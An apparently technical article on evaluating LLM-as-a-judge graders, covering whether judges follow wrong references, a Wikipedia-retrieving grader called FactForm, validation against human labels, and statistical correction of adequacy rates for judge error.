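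Comparing an answer with a reference is sometimes harder than checking the answer directly. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, a program can easily check the response for a loop. Checking whether the response is the same network as the reference is much harder, and a different network with a loop would be just as good.

### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A reference helps only if the judge uses it. Lee and colleagues tested whether judges do this by replacing correct references with wrong ones. For each question, taken from one of four datasets, they wrote one response giving the correct answer and another giving the wrong answer from the replacement reference. A judge that follows the reference it is given should accept whichever response matches it.

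One version of the test replaced the reference answer with a random answer of the same type from the same dataset. For example, "Bing Russell" replaced "Shere Khan" as the answer to who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. In the other version, GPT-5 wrote a plausible wrong answer. The table gives the judges' accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions. A judgment counts as accurate if it follows the reference the judge was given, whether original or replaced.

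| Judge | Original reference | Random replacement | Original reference | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 98.7% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

GPT-4o's 49.8% accuracy came from rejecting most responses rather than from guessing. When the reference was a random replacement for the original answer, GPT-4o accepted only 14.0% of the responses that matched it. It also rejected 85.5% of the responses that gave the original answer, and these rejections counted as correct because the responses no longer matched the reference.

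The judges were relying on what they had learned in training. Lee and colleagues showed this by replacing the reference with a judge's own wrong answer. Accuracy was then almost the same as with the original reference, so the judges could follow a wrong reference if it matched their own answer. In the *Jungle Book* example, GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning that the reference was incorrect and rejected the response that matched it. Accuracy also fell more when the replacement was a famous person, about whom a judge has learned more.

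Better instructions helped GPT-4o only a little. Telling it to rely solely on the reference reduced the drop on SciQ with random replacements from 48.7 to 34.1 percentage points. Asking it to reason first increased that drop to 66.2 points, but reduced the drop with plausible replacements. GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B did far better than the models without built-in reasoning. But a reasoning model with only 4 billion parameters still fell from 98.3% to 58.3%, so training a model to reason does not reliably solve the problem.

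Many real datasets contain outdated references, though references as absurd as "Bing Russell" are rare. If the reference is more recent than the judge's training data, a judge that relies on its training data over the reference will reject up-to-date answers. Lee and colleagues found smaller drops for facts that change quickly, probably because judges are less confident about them. Facts that were stable for decades and then changed, such as the name of the British monarch, may be a greater danger.

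A judge can make mistakes by following a reference that is older than its own knowledge. In Feng and colleagues' test, the reference list still gives Cleveland as the largest city in Ohio. A judge using a 2026 model followed the list and rejected "Columbus", which is correct. GPT-5's tendency to follow references is therefore an advantage only when the references are correct.

### FactForm, a grader that looks up facts

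Feng and colleagues found that labels based on reference answers could lead researchers to choose a worse confidence measure. They then developed FactForm, a grader that relies on the reference when the response matches it and looks for other evidence when it doesn't.

Given only the question, a language model writes up to three search queries for Wikipedia, and a program keeps about 4,000 characters of the most relevant passages. The model then writes a note of at most six sentences, listing every acceptable answer it finds in the passages and any ambiguity in the question. Because the model has not yet been given the response, it can't search selectively for evidence that supports the response. The same note can be used for every sampled response to the question.

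Next, a judge receives the question, the references, the note and one response, and fills in a form with a fixed set of options for each field:

1. Does the response commit to one answer, offer several without choosing, or give none?
2. How does the answer compare with the references: equivalent, more specific, less precise, only some of the items requested, or different?
3. If it doesn't match a reference, does the note support it, contradict it or leave the matter open?
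4. If the answer is different and the note doesn't settle it, is it correct according to the judge's own knowledge?
5. Does the response make a false statement about the very thing the question asks?

A program then looks up the score for that combination of choices.

| What the judge found | Score |
|---|---|
| No real answer | 0 |
| Several answers without a choice | 0.25 |
| Equivalent to a reference, or more specific | 1 |
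| No match, but the note supports the answer | 1 |
| No match, and the note contradicts the answer | 0 |
| Less precise than the references, note inconclusive | 0.85 |
| Only some of the requested items, note inconclusive | 0.6 |
| Different, note inconclusive, judge believes it correct | 0.75 |
| Different, note inconclusive, judge unsure | 0.5 |
| Different, note inconclusive, judge believes it incorrect | 0 |

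A false statement about the thing asked multiplies the score by 0.25. The judge also estimates the probability h that a careful fact-checker would accept the response. If B is the score from the form, the final score is

s = 0.9B + 0.1h.

For "Columbus", the judge marks the answer as different from the references but finds that the note supports it, so B is 1. Since h is also close to 1, the final score is 1.00 despite the outdated reference. If a response named the right city but the judge found a false statement in it about what was asked, B would be 0.25. With an h of 0.1, the final score would be 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.235.

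In earlier graders, judgements such as "partly correct" and "cannot judge" often changed from one run to the next, and most of the answers marked "cannot judge" were right. The table gives similar scores to judgements that a model easily confuses. When the note is inconclusive, for example, the scores for "less precise" and "equivalent" differ by 0.15. The form supplies nine-tenths of the final score, so a switch between those two options changes its contribution by at most 0.135. The small share of the final score given to h separates answers that took the same path through the form. Without it, FactForm's AUROC in the test below would have been 0.949 instead of 0.985.

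### How well FactForm works

Feng and colleagues tested the finished grader on 998 answers from EVOUNA, each to a different question that they had not used in development. They set the criteria for success beforehand and stored all the scores before anyone labelled the answers.

People labelled 400 of the 998 answers. These included all 167 on which FactForm disagreed with at least one of three language-model judges that were given only the references. The other 233 were chosen at random from the remaining 831 and weighted more heavily in the averages to represent the unlabelled answers. Two annotators saw only the question and the answer and looked up the facts themselves. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.74 overall but 0.50 on the 167 disputed answers. A third annotator settled disagreements. The final labels were 272 correct and 112 incorrect, with 16 refusals or undecidable cases.

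The labels also show how misleading references can be. About 30% of the answers marked incorrect in EVOUNA were factually correct, while about 4% of those marked correct were factually wrong. Fixing both kinds of mistake would raise the share of correct answers in the sample by about 12 percentage points. Part of the gap reflects different criteria, because Wang and colleagues based some labels on reference answers they knew were wrong.

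In the next table, the lenient error is the average score a grader gave to wrong answers, and the strict error is how far its average score for right answers fell short of 1. For a grader that gives only yes-or-no verdicts, these are one minus specificity and one minus sensitivity. The balanced error is the average of the lenient and strict errors. The last column, calculated from those two errors, shows the adequacy rate each grader would report for a model whose true rate is 0.60.

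| Grader | Lenient error | Strict error | Balanced error | AUROC | Reported rate (true rate 0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.11 |
| Token F1 | 0.069 | 0.666 | 0.368 | 0.806 | 0.23 |
| Containment | 0.058 | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.829 | 0.45 |
| BEM | 0.395 | 0.153 | 0.274 | 0.854 | 0.67 |
| PEDANTS | 0.318 | 0.164 | 0.241 | 0.850 | 0.63 |
| Language model, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.930 | 0.53 |
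| Language model, yes or no | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 | 0.894 | 0.49 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 | 0.985 | 0.58 |

FactForm had the lowest balanced error, at 0.077, followed by the yes-or-no judge at 0.112. FactForm rejects far fewer right answers than that judge but accepts more wrong ones. The rate measured with PEDANTS is close to the true rate only because its false rejections and false acceptances nearly cancel. If the true rate were 0.20, the measured rate would be 0.42 with PEDANTS and 0.24 with FactForm.

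The ranking does not depend much on how people settled their disagreements. Using the stricter annotator's label in every dispute gives balanced errors of 0.101 for FactForm and 0.126 for the yes-or-no judge, and using the other annotator's label gives 0.085 and 0.128.

FactForm's advantage comes entirely from answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect, where its balanced error was 0.156 and each of the three reference-based judges had at least 0.316. On answers that EVOUNA marks correct, the yes-or-no judge had a lower balanced error than FactForm (0.192 versus 0.244).

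The retrieved facts and the form both help reduce error. When the yes-or-no judge also received FactForm's note, its balanced error fell from 0.112 to 0.095, closing about half the gap to FactForm. The remaining difference is small enough to be due to chance. FactForm had a balanced error of 0.087 without the note, and 0.092 with the note but without the form.

Wrong or loosely worded notes can mislead the judge. One system was asked which number on the Beaufort scale corresponds to a gale, and it answered 9 when the reference was 8. The wrong answer scored 0.98 because the note stated that a gale spans forces 8 and 9. The judge also read a correct answer too literally. For a question about which team is nicknamed the "Black Caps", the answer "New Zealand Cricket" scored 0.02 because the judge did not treat it as the name of the national team.

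All of these results used one judge model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra as the judge, FactForm's advantage in balanced error disappeared. On the 285 labelled answers that all the language-model graders scored, its balanced error was 0.071, compared with about 0.05 for the reference-based judges, a difference that could be due to chance. These were also easier cases, because Terra had declined to score many of the others under the reference-based judges' instructions. FactForm still ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably, with an AUROC of 0.982 compared with at most 0.970.

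### Choosing a method

Exact match takes almost no compute, returns the same result every time and rarely accepts a wrong answer. It is too strict to measure an adequacy rate by itself, but it works well as a first step, after which an evaluator can send the responses that don't match to a better judge. Containment finds many more right answers with the same compute. Token F1 had a higher lenient error than containment and more than twice the strict error, so there is little reason to prefer it.

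BEM and PEDANTS run on a local computer and need no paid service. They suit short answers copied from a text, the kind BEM was trained on. They are a poor choice for judging full-sentence answers from language models because they accept a high share of wrong answers.

When a question has one right answer and the reference is current, few classifiers do better than a recent language model that compares the response with the reference. Even a small model can do this well, and the version that gives a yes-or-no verdict suits uses where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. Researchers can check whether a judge model follows its references by replacing a few of them with wrong ones, as Lee and colleagues did.

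FactForm is most useful when references are old or incomplete and the subject is well covered on Wikipedia. Feng and colleagues tested it only on short factual answers in English. With two runs each, FactForm cost about $0.0034 per answer, compared with $0.0008 for a reference-based judge. Sampling several answers to each question reduces the cost difference, because the answers share a note. At the same prices, ten answers to the same question, with one run each, would cost about $0.0012 per answer with FactForm and $0.0004 with a reference-based judge.

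None of these tests covers the open questions for which Ilia and Aziz designed PROBAR, where reference lists are almost always incomplete. FactForm's notes are supposed to list every acceptable answer, which should help, but a short note can't list every good answer to "What is a date?" FactForm's score table also gives only 0.25 to responses that offer several answers, even though annotators accepted 69% of those in the test. For open questions, researchers would need to change that rule and check the grader again on their own labelled sample.

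## Checking a classifier against human judgement

A classifier that did well in a published test may do worse on other questions or on answers from another model. Before relying on it, researchers need to compare its verdicts with human labels on a sample of the kind of answers they plan to measure.

### Setting up the check

The labelled sample should come from the same models and types of question that the classifier will grade. *Beyond Case Law* used GPT-4o to grade five models' answers to questions about Korean fire-safety rules, but checked the grades only on GPT-4o's own answers. When the models were given the relevant legal documents, GPT-4o accepted 47.3% of Exaone 3.5 7.8B's answers but only 18.0% of Qwen3-8B's. Yet the two models scored almost the same (81.7% and 79.5%) on multiple-choice questions about the same regulations. Qwen3-8B may be worse at writing such answers, or GPT-4o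 may reject more of its good ones. Finding out which would require human labels for Qwen3-8B's answers.

A random sample of answers from a good model will contain few inadequate ones, so researchers often seek out extra inadequate answers to label. They then have to weight the labels to correct for the imbalance. Suppose a classifier accepts 900 of 1,000 answers and rejects 100. People label 100 of the accepted answers and find 5 inadequate, then label all 100 rejected answers and find 20 adequate. Counting the 200 labels equally gives a sensitivity of 95/115 = 0.83 and a specificity of 80/85 = 0.94. But each labelled acceptance represents nine accepted answers, so the full set contains about 855 correct acceptances and 45 false ones. Weighting the labels accordingly gives a sensitivity of 855/875 = 0.98 and a specificity of only 80/125 = 0.64.

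A classifier can't be tested fairly on the labels used to design it. Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CulturalRiddles*, had language models judge answers to riddles from dozens of communities around the world. They used 15% of each community's riddles to develop the judges' instructions and tested the judges on the other 85%. Because they split the data by riddle, the test included no answers to riddles they had used to adjust the instructions.

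Without such a division, the best of several candidates will look better than it is. If 15 classifiers were equally accurate, and their measured accuracies varied independently with a standard error of 2 percentage points, the highest score would be about 3.5 points too high on average. The bias is smaller when the classifiers tend to fail on the same answers, as the 15 combinations that Ilia and Aziz compared probably did.

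Researchers also need to allow for the overlap between sampled answers to the same question. If each question has m answers, and the judge's errors on the same question have a correlation of r, the effective sample size is the total number of answers divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten answers per question and a correlation of 0.3, 500 answers are equivalent to 500/3.7, or about 135, independent answers. One remedy is to resample whole questions when calculating confidence intervals, as Nguyen and colleagues did with riddles.

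The results should include both error rates, or preferably all four counts, and the agreement between people on the same answers. They should also show each model and question type separately.

### A worked example with legal answers

The check in *Beyond Case Law* produced this table. The figures are percentages of all the answers that people rated.

| | Human: adequate | Human: inadequate | Total |
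|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 61.2 | 0.9 | 62.1 |
| Judge rejects | 10.8 | 27.1 | 37.9 |
| Total | 72.0 | 28.0 | 100 |

The judge agrees with people on 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3% of the answers. Its sensitivity is 61.2/72.0 = 0.85 and its specificity is 27.1/28.0 = 0.97. Expected chance agreement is 0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280 = 0.553, so

κ = (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) = 0.74.

The two human raters, with their kappa of 0.88, agreed with each other more closely than the judge agreed with people.

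The judge wrongly rejected 12 adequate answers for every inadequate one it accepted, so it would give an adequacy rate of 62.1%, compared with 72.0% from human judgement. Researchers can use the error rates to adjust the estimate, but only if they know those rates precisely enough.

Suppose people had rated only 100 answers, 28 of them inadequate, and the judge had rejected 27 of the 28. Its specificity would be 0.96, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.82 to 0.99, so it might accept anywhere from about 1% to 18% of inadequate answers. Even rejecting all 28 would be weak evidence, because a judge that accepts 10% of inadequate answers has a 5% chance of doing that. With 271 correct rejections out of 280 inadequate answers, the interval narrows to between 0.94 and 0.98.

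The sample must contain enough inadequate answers, whatever its total size. If only 5% of a model's answers were inadequate, researchers would have to label about 5,600 randomly chosen answers to find 280. The same problem arises for sensitivity when a weak model gives few adequate answers.

In *Beyond Case Law*, the judge's false rejections were most common when the official answer was short and the model's answer gave more detail. The judge also rejected some answers that were correct but less complete than the official one, possibly because its instructions required an answer to be "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer". The answers it wrongly accepted were mostly generic ones that left out something essential, such as the name of the responsible ministry.

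### Why matching human agreement is not enough

A judge can agree with people as often as people agree with each other, but its disagreements with them can fall on very different answers. People may differ mainly on borderline cases, while the judge also gets clear ones wrong. Researchers often argue that matching the human agreement rate makes a judge good enough, which is partly reasonable because nobody can expect a judge to predict labels that people themselves can't reproduce.

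In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied how 14 models reply when a user disputes their answer. Llama 3.3 70B labelled each reply according to whether the model maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its original claim. One reply contained "You are right!" and an apology but repeated that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, which counts as maintaining the claim.

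An expert labelled 320 of the replies, and a second expert independently labelled 100 of those. On the four-way label, kappa was 0.52 between the judge and the first expert and 0.54 between the two experts. By this measure, the judge agreed with the first expert almost as well as the second expert did. However, the experts agreed on 69 of the 100 replies they both labelled, and the judge gave the same label on only 31 of those 69 (44.9%).

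The two kappas are hard to compare because they come from different samples. The judge matched the first expert on 70.9% of all 320 replies. On the 100 replies that both experts rated, it matched the first expert at most 62 times, even if we add all 31 replies on which the experts disagreed to the 31 above, on which all three agreed. The shared replies were evidently harder for the judge than the rest. The second expert matched the first on 69 of them, so a comparison on the same 100 replies would have shown the judge behind the second expert.

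Averaging over several labels made the problem even harder to see. Alnasser and colleagues also had the judge label three other aspects of each reply, such as what evidence the model offered. Over all four labels, the mean kappa was 0.67 between judge and expert and 0.58 between the experts, so the judge looked better than a human expert.

Most of the difficulty was in deciding how much a claim had changed. When Alnasser and colleagues merged "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced", the judge matched the experts on 85.2% of the replies where the experts agreed with each other. The finding that models kept their claim in some form in about 83% of replies is therefore more reliable than the split between maintained (65.0%) and modified (18.4%). Researchers who use detailed adequacy labels should likewise check them at the level of detail they intend to report.

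The judges in *CulturalRiddles* did better, but they also had weaknesses that the overall agreement did not show. Native speakers labelled the answers from 28 model configurations, and a second native speaker relabelled some of the answers. On 4,018 answers with two human labels, kappa for whether an answer was correct was 0.80 between people and 0.79 to 0.81 for the two judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

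The judges were nonetheless lenient towards the strongest models. In a larger sample of 25,370 labelled answers, both judges accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.5 Flash alone accepted 24.6% and 19.8% respectively. Near misses seem to be the main reason, since each judge accepted about 58% of the human-rejected answers whose wording was most similar to the reference answer. Stronger models probably produce more near misses, so a false acceptance rate measured on weak models' answers may be too low for strong ones.

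Each judge also rejected 25% to 29% of the answers that people had marked as valid but different from the reference, compared with about 5% of those that people had simply marked correct. If most good answers to an open question differ from the reference, a similar judge would reject about a quarter of them, which would lower PROBAR.

Agreement also varied by language, with kappa ranging from 0.65 for riddles in Swahili to 0.98 for riddles in Belarusian and Catalan. The overall kappa is therefore a poor guide to how reliable the judges are in Swahili. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that native speakers review more of the Swahili answers.

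Using two judges helps find doubtful cases. People disagreed about 27% of the answers on which the judges disagreed, 8.4 times the rate for the other answers. Having people label those answers is a good use of limited labelling time. But the two judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent judges.

### The alternative annotator test

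*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed a formal test of whether a language model can replace human annotators. The test compares the model with each annotator on the same answers, instead of comparing two separate agreement figures. It needs at least three annotators, and the paper suggests having them label 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well the judge and that annotator agree with the remaining ones. Suppose Ana and Chloe accept an answer, Ben rejects it, and the judge accepts it. When Ben is left out, the judge agrees with both remaining annotators and Ben agrees with neither, so the judge wins. When Ana is left out, she and the judge both agree with Chloe but not with Ben, so they tie. Leaving out Chloe also gives a tie.

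For each annotator, researchers then calculate two shares over all the answers. One, ρ(judge), is the share on which the judge wins or ties, and the other, ρ(human), is the share on which the annotator wins or ties. The judge passes against that annotator if a statistical test supports the claim that

ρ(judge) > ρ(human) − ε.

The margin ε allows the judge to be slightly worse than a human annotator, because it is cheaper and faster. The paper suggests 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for skilled non-experts and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge can replace the annotators if it passes against at least half of them, after a correction for running several tests.

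In an invented example, Ben is left out, and the judge and Ben tie on 90 of 100 answers, the judge wins 4 and Ben wins 6. This makes ρ(judge) 0.94 and ρ(human) 0.96. The difference of 0.02 has a standard error of about 0.03, so it is clearly smaller than a margin of 0.15, and the judge passes against Ben.

The test assumes that the annotators represent the people whose judgement matters and that they label independently. If the annotators share a misconception, a judge that makes the same mistakes will score well. The usual statistical test also assumes that the answers are independent, but ten answers sampled for the same question are not. Most importantly, the margin sets how much worse than a person the judge can be and still pass, and statistics can't determine what margin is acceptable for a particular use.

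The test can also be too easy to pass when inadequate answers are rare. Suppose three annotators agree on all 100 answers and reject only five. A program that accepts everything then ties with each annotator on 95 answers and loses on five. The difference is 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.02, so with a margin of 0.15 the program passes against all three annotators, even though its specificity is 0. Researchers should therefore check specificity separately.

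### Repeatability and correctness

A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small language models as judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both running on a local computer. Nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and each model scored every answer three times with the same instructions.

| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
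|---|---|---|
| Answers with the same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average difference from the human score, in either direction | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average amount by which the judge's score was too high | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Llama 3 8B was the more repeatable judge but had the larger errors. Both judges were too lenient. Their scores correlated better with each other (0.531) than with the human scores, so comparing the judges only with each other would have made both look more accurate than they were.

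The human annotators agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs, so inconsistent human scores can't explain the judges' poor results. But all the answers came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and the results may not carry over to newer judges or to answers from better models.

The judges' performance also depended on the type of question. There were 60 answers of each type, so small differences in correlation between types could be due to chance.

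| Question type | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.592 | 0.678 |
| Instruction following | 0.462 | 0.154 |
| Mathematics | 0.026 | 0.506 |
| Reasoning | 0.076 | 0.130 |
| Writing | 0.156 | 0.132 |

For mathematics, Llama 3 8B's scores were almost unrelated to the human scores, while Qwen2.5 7B's were moderately related. The overall correlations of 0.275 and 0.340 don't show this difference in mathematics.

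Running a judge twice on the same answers is still worthwhile, because inconsistent verdicts prove that it makes errors. If two runs disagree on 20% of the answers, one of them must be wrong in each of those cases, so their average error rate is at least 10%. Matching verdicts do not prove that the judge is accurate, since both can be wrong.

Taking a majority vote over several runs removes some random errors, but it can make systematic ones worse. If a judge has a 90% chance of accepting a particular inadequate answer on each run, the majority of five independent runs will accept it 99% of the time.

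### Why judges and experts disagree

In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) turned multiple-choice exam questions into open ones by removing the options. Six medical experts then judged answers from four models, using the official answer as a guide. The experts could discard unclear questions, and the researchers excluded one expert whose labels on a set of control questions differed from everyone else's.

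Kappa between the experts and the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was 0.649 on the remaining 743 answers. The experts accepted 220 answers and the judge accepted 270. Together, these figures imply 83 false acceptances and 33 false rejections, so the medical judge was too lenient overall, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.84. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* had the same sensitivity, but its specificity of 0.97 made it too strict overall.

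The remaining experts agreed with each other much more closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.921. But that figure comes from only 15 control questions, so the size of the gap between the experts and the judge is uncertain.

To find out what caused such disagreements, a senior physician reviewed 74 cases in which one expert had contradicted the unanimous verdict of seven other AI judges. The physician excluded three because their official answers were out of date, and looked for recurring features in the remaining 71. Some answers had more than one of these features and others had none.

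| Feature of the answer | Cases | Expert accepted, judges rejected | Expert rejected, judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected content plus a faulty addition | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Valid answer to another reading of the question | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Less specific than the official answer | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Medical term that does not exist | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| Real medical term used wrongly | 4 | 1 | 3 |
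| Medical term misspelt or miswritten | 10 | 1 | 9 |

The judges mostly looked for the official answer. They accepted responses that contained it, even when the rest had a serious mistake, and usually rejected valid responses that lacked it. They also tended to overlook invented or misspelt medical terms when the meaning was clear, whereas the experts often treated such terms as signs that the answer was unreliable.

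The counts do not measure how common each cause is among all disagreements, because the physician reviewed only cases in which seven judges were unanimous. They also include 28 cases from the expert the researchers had excluded. Without that expert, the number of answers that are valid under another reading of the question falls from 20 to 7, though the experts accepted all 7.

Clearer instructions could settle some of these disagreements, as Lasik and colleagues suggest. If a misspelt drug name makes an answer unacceptable, the criterion given to both the annotators and the judge should say so.

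Other readings of a question are harder to handle, because removing the answer options created many of them. Three of the exam questions asked which of several statements was incorrect. Without the options, the models made up their own false statements, which answered the question as worded but could not match the official answer. For questions like these, researchers need to instruct the judge to treat the official answer as one of many acceptable answers, and include such questions in the labelled sample to check whether it follows the instruction.

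## Correcting an adequacy rate for classifier error

If researchers know a classifier's sensitivity and specificity, they can calculate how much its errors shift the adequacy rate on average and reverse the shift. This correction works best for averages over many prompts. It can make an estimate worse if the error rates were measured on another model's answers.

### How errors change the rate

Let θ be the true adequacy rate, s the classifier's sensitivity and c its specificity. The classifier accepts a share s of the adequate responses and a share 1 − c of the inadequate ones, so the expected observed rate is

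p = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ).

On OPT-30B's responses, the classifier that Ilia and Aziz chose for reading comprehension has a sensitivity of 212/266 = 0.80 and a specificity of 168/234 = 0.72. So a prompt whose responses are all adequate will get a PROBAR of about 0.80 on average, and one with no adequate responses will get about 0.28.

| True rate | Expected observed rate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | +0.28 |
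| 0.25 | 0.41 | +0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.54 | +0.04 |
| 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | −0.08 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

The errors cancel when the true rate is (1 − c) / (2 − s − c), which is 0.58 here. OPT-30B's true rate of 0.53 was near that value, so the classifier's estimate of 0.56 was close. With the same error rates, its estimate for a much weaker or stronger model would have been considerably less accurate.

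### Reversing the formula

Solving the equation for θ gives

θ̂ = (p̂ + c − 1) / (s + c − 1),

where p̂ is the observed rate and θ̂ is the corrected one. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for working out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The denominator is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts adequate and inadequate responses equally often. For the OPT-30B responses J is 0.515, so an observed rate of 0.50 becomes (0.50 − 0.282) / 0.515 = 0.42.

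Dividing by J also magnifies chance variation. With ten responses and an observed rate of 0.50, it raises the standard error from 0.16 to 0.31. Bringing the error back down to 0.16 would take 38 responses, because the number needed is proportional to 1/J². The correction can also produce an impossible rate, such as 1.20 when the classifier accepts nine of ten responses.

A second problem with correcting single prompts is that s and c are averages over many prompts. Suppose one prompt is easy to judge, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, and its true rate is 0.90. The expected observed rate is 0.86, which is close to the true rate, but correcting it with the average s and c gives 1.12. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) had this problem when it applied the same formula to judges' scores on four subsets of its data. The subsets were easier than the full set used to estimate the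 error rates, so the correction overshot, and the paper kept the uncorrected scores as its main results.

The correction is therefore better suited to an average over many prompts, where chance variation is small and the average error rates apply. It also does not help rank prompts, which is what Ilia and Aziz used PROBAR for, because applying the same linear formula to every prompt leaves their order unchanged.

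### Errors that all answers to a prompt share

The standard errors above assume that the verdicts on a prompt's responses are independent. But a judge that misreads part of a passage will probably make the same mistake about every response that depends on that part.

To see the effect, score each verdict and each human label as 1 for adequate and 0 for inadequate, and define the judge's error on a response as the verdict minus the label. Let v be the variance of this error and r the correlation between the errors on two responses to the same prompt. The average error over N responses then has the variance

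(v/N) × [1 + (N − 1)r] = v × [r + (1 − r)/N].

As N grows, (1 − r)/N approaches zero but r stays the same, so the variance never falls below vr. For the OPT-30B responses, v is 0.24. The table uses r = 0.3 as an illustration.

| Responses per prompt | Standard deviation of average error, r = 0 | Standard deviation of average error, r = 0.3 | Equivalent number of independent responses, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
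| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 3.3 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.27 | 3.3 |

Some of this correlation would exist even if the judge were equally reliable on every prompt. For example, when all the responses to a prompt are adequate, the only possible errors are false rejections. The Rogan–Gladen formula corrects for this part of the correlation on average, but it can't correct for errors that come from the judge misunderstanding a particular prompt.

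Ilia and Aziz expected that more samples would make PROBAR more robust to the classifier's mistakes. The formula supports this only for the part of the error that differs between responses. In their test, AUROC rose with the number of responses, but five did nearly as well as ten. Shared errors could explain this, but the evidence is weak because the smaller sets were subsets of the same ten responses, so similar results were likely anyway. They released their responses and labels, so other researchers could calculate r directly.

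To estimate an average over prompts, it is better to add prompts than responses, because responses to the same prompt share errors. For a single prompt, the first five or ten responses bring most of the benefit if r is around 0.3. Going from ten responses to 100 would cut the sampling error from 0.16 to 0.05 for a true rate of 0.5, but the judge's error would only fall from 0.30 to 0.27.

Asking the same judge again helps even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times. On one benchmark, the correlation between ratings of the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. These correlations are probably too high to use for r, because different answers to one prompt should be less correlated than repeated ratings of one answer.

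Different judges also make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

### Confidence intervals

A corrected rate is uncertain partly because s and c are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that takes this into account. It starts from the variance

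Var(θ̂) = [p̂(1 − p̂)/n + (1 − θ̂)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ̂² s(1 − s)/m₁] / J²,

where n is the number of responses with only a verdict, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of inadequate and adequate responses in the labelled sample. The first term is the uncertainty in the observed rate, the second comes from specificity and the third from sensitivity. To make the interval more reliable for small samples, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind s and c, and about two of each to the count behind p̂. They also shift the centre slightly and cut off values below 0 or above 1.

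Suppose the classifier accepts half of 10,000 new responses, and we estimate s and c from the 500 labelled OPT-30B responses. The corrected rate is 0.42, with a 95% interval of 0.34 to 0.50. If we ignored the classifier's errors, the interval would be 0.49 to 0.51. For a single prompt with five of ten responses accepted, the corrected interval is 0 to 0.94.

More verdicts reduce only the first term, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) also points out. Even with unlimited verdicts, the standard error in this example would fall only from 0.040 to 0.039.

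The formula treats the labelled responses as independent, but the 500 OPT-30B labels cover only 50 passages. If errors on the same passage had a correlation of 0.3, the interval should be up to about twice as wide. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) accounts for this dependence in its own data, counting 210 responses as an effective sample of 13 because responses to the same question are graded on the same points.

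Lee and colleagues tested their interval in a simulation with a specificity of 0.7, a sensitivity of 0.9, 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels. They repeated it 10,000 times for each of 21 true rates. The corrected 95% interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected one almost never did, except at a few true rates where the errors cancelled.

They also show how to divide a fixed labelling budget. For an accurate judge, the interval is shortest when

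m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p̂ − 1) × √[(1 − c) / (1 − s)].

If the judge accepts 80% of responses and its two error rates are equal, the labeled sample should contain one inadequate response for every four adequate ones. Researchers don't know which responses are adequate until someone labels them, so they start with a small pilot sample, perhaps ten of each kind, and then adjust the mix.

### When human labels alone are better

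Researchers who have human labels could skip the classifier and calculate the share of labelled responses that are adequate. For a true rate near 0.42, 500 labels would give a standard error of 0.022, compared with 0.039 for the Rogan–Gladen estimate using the same number of labels. The Rogan–Gladen estimate would remain less precise however many verdicts the classifier produced.

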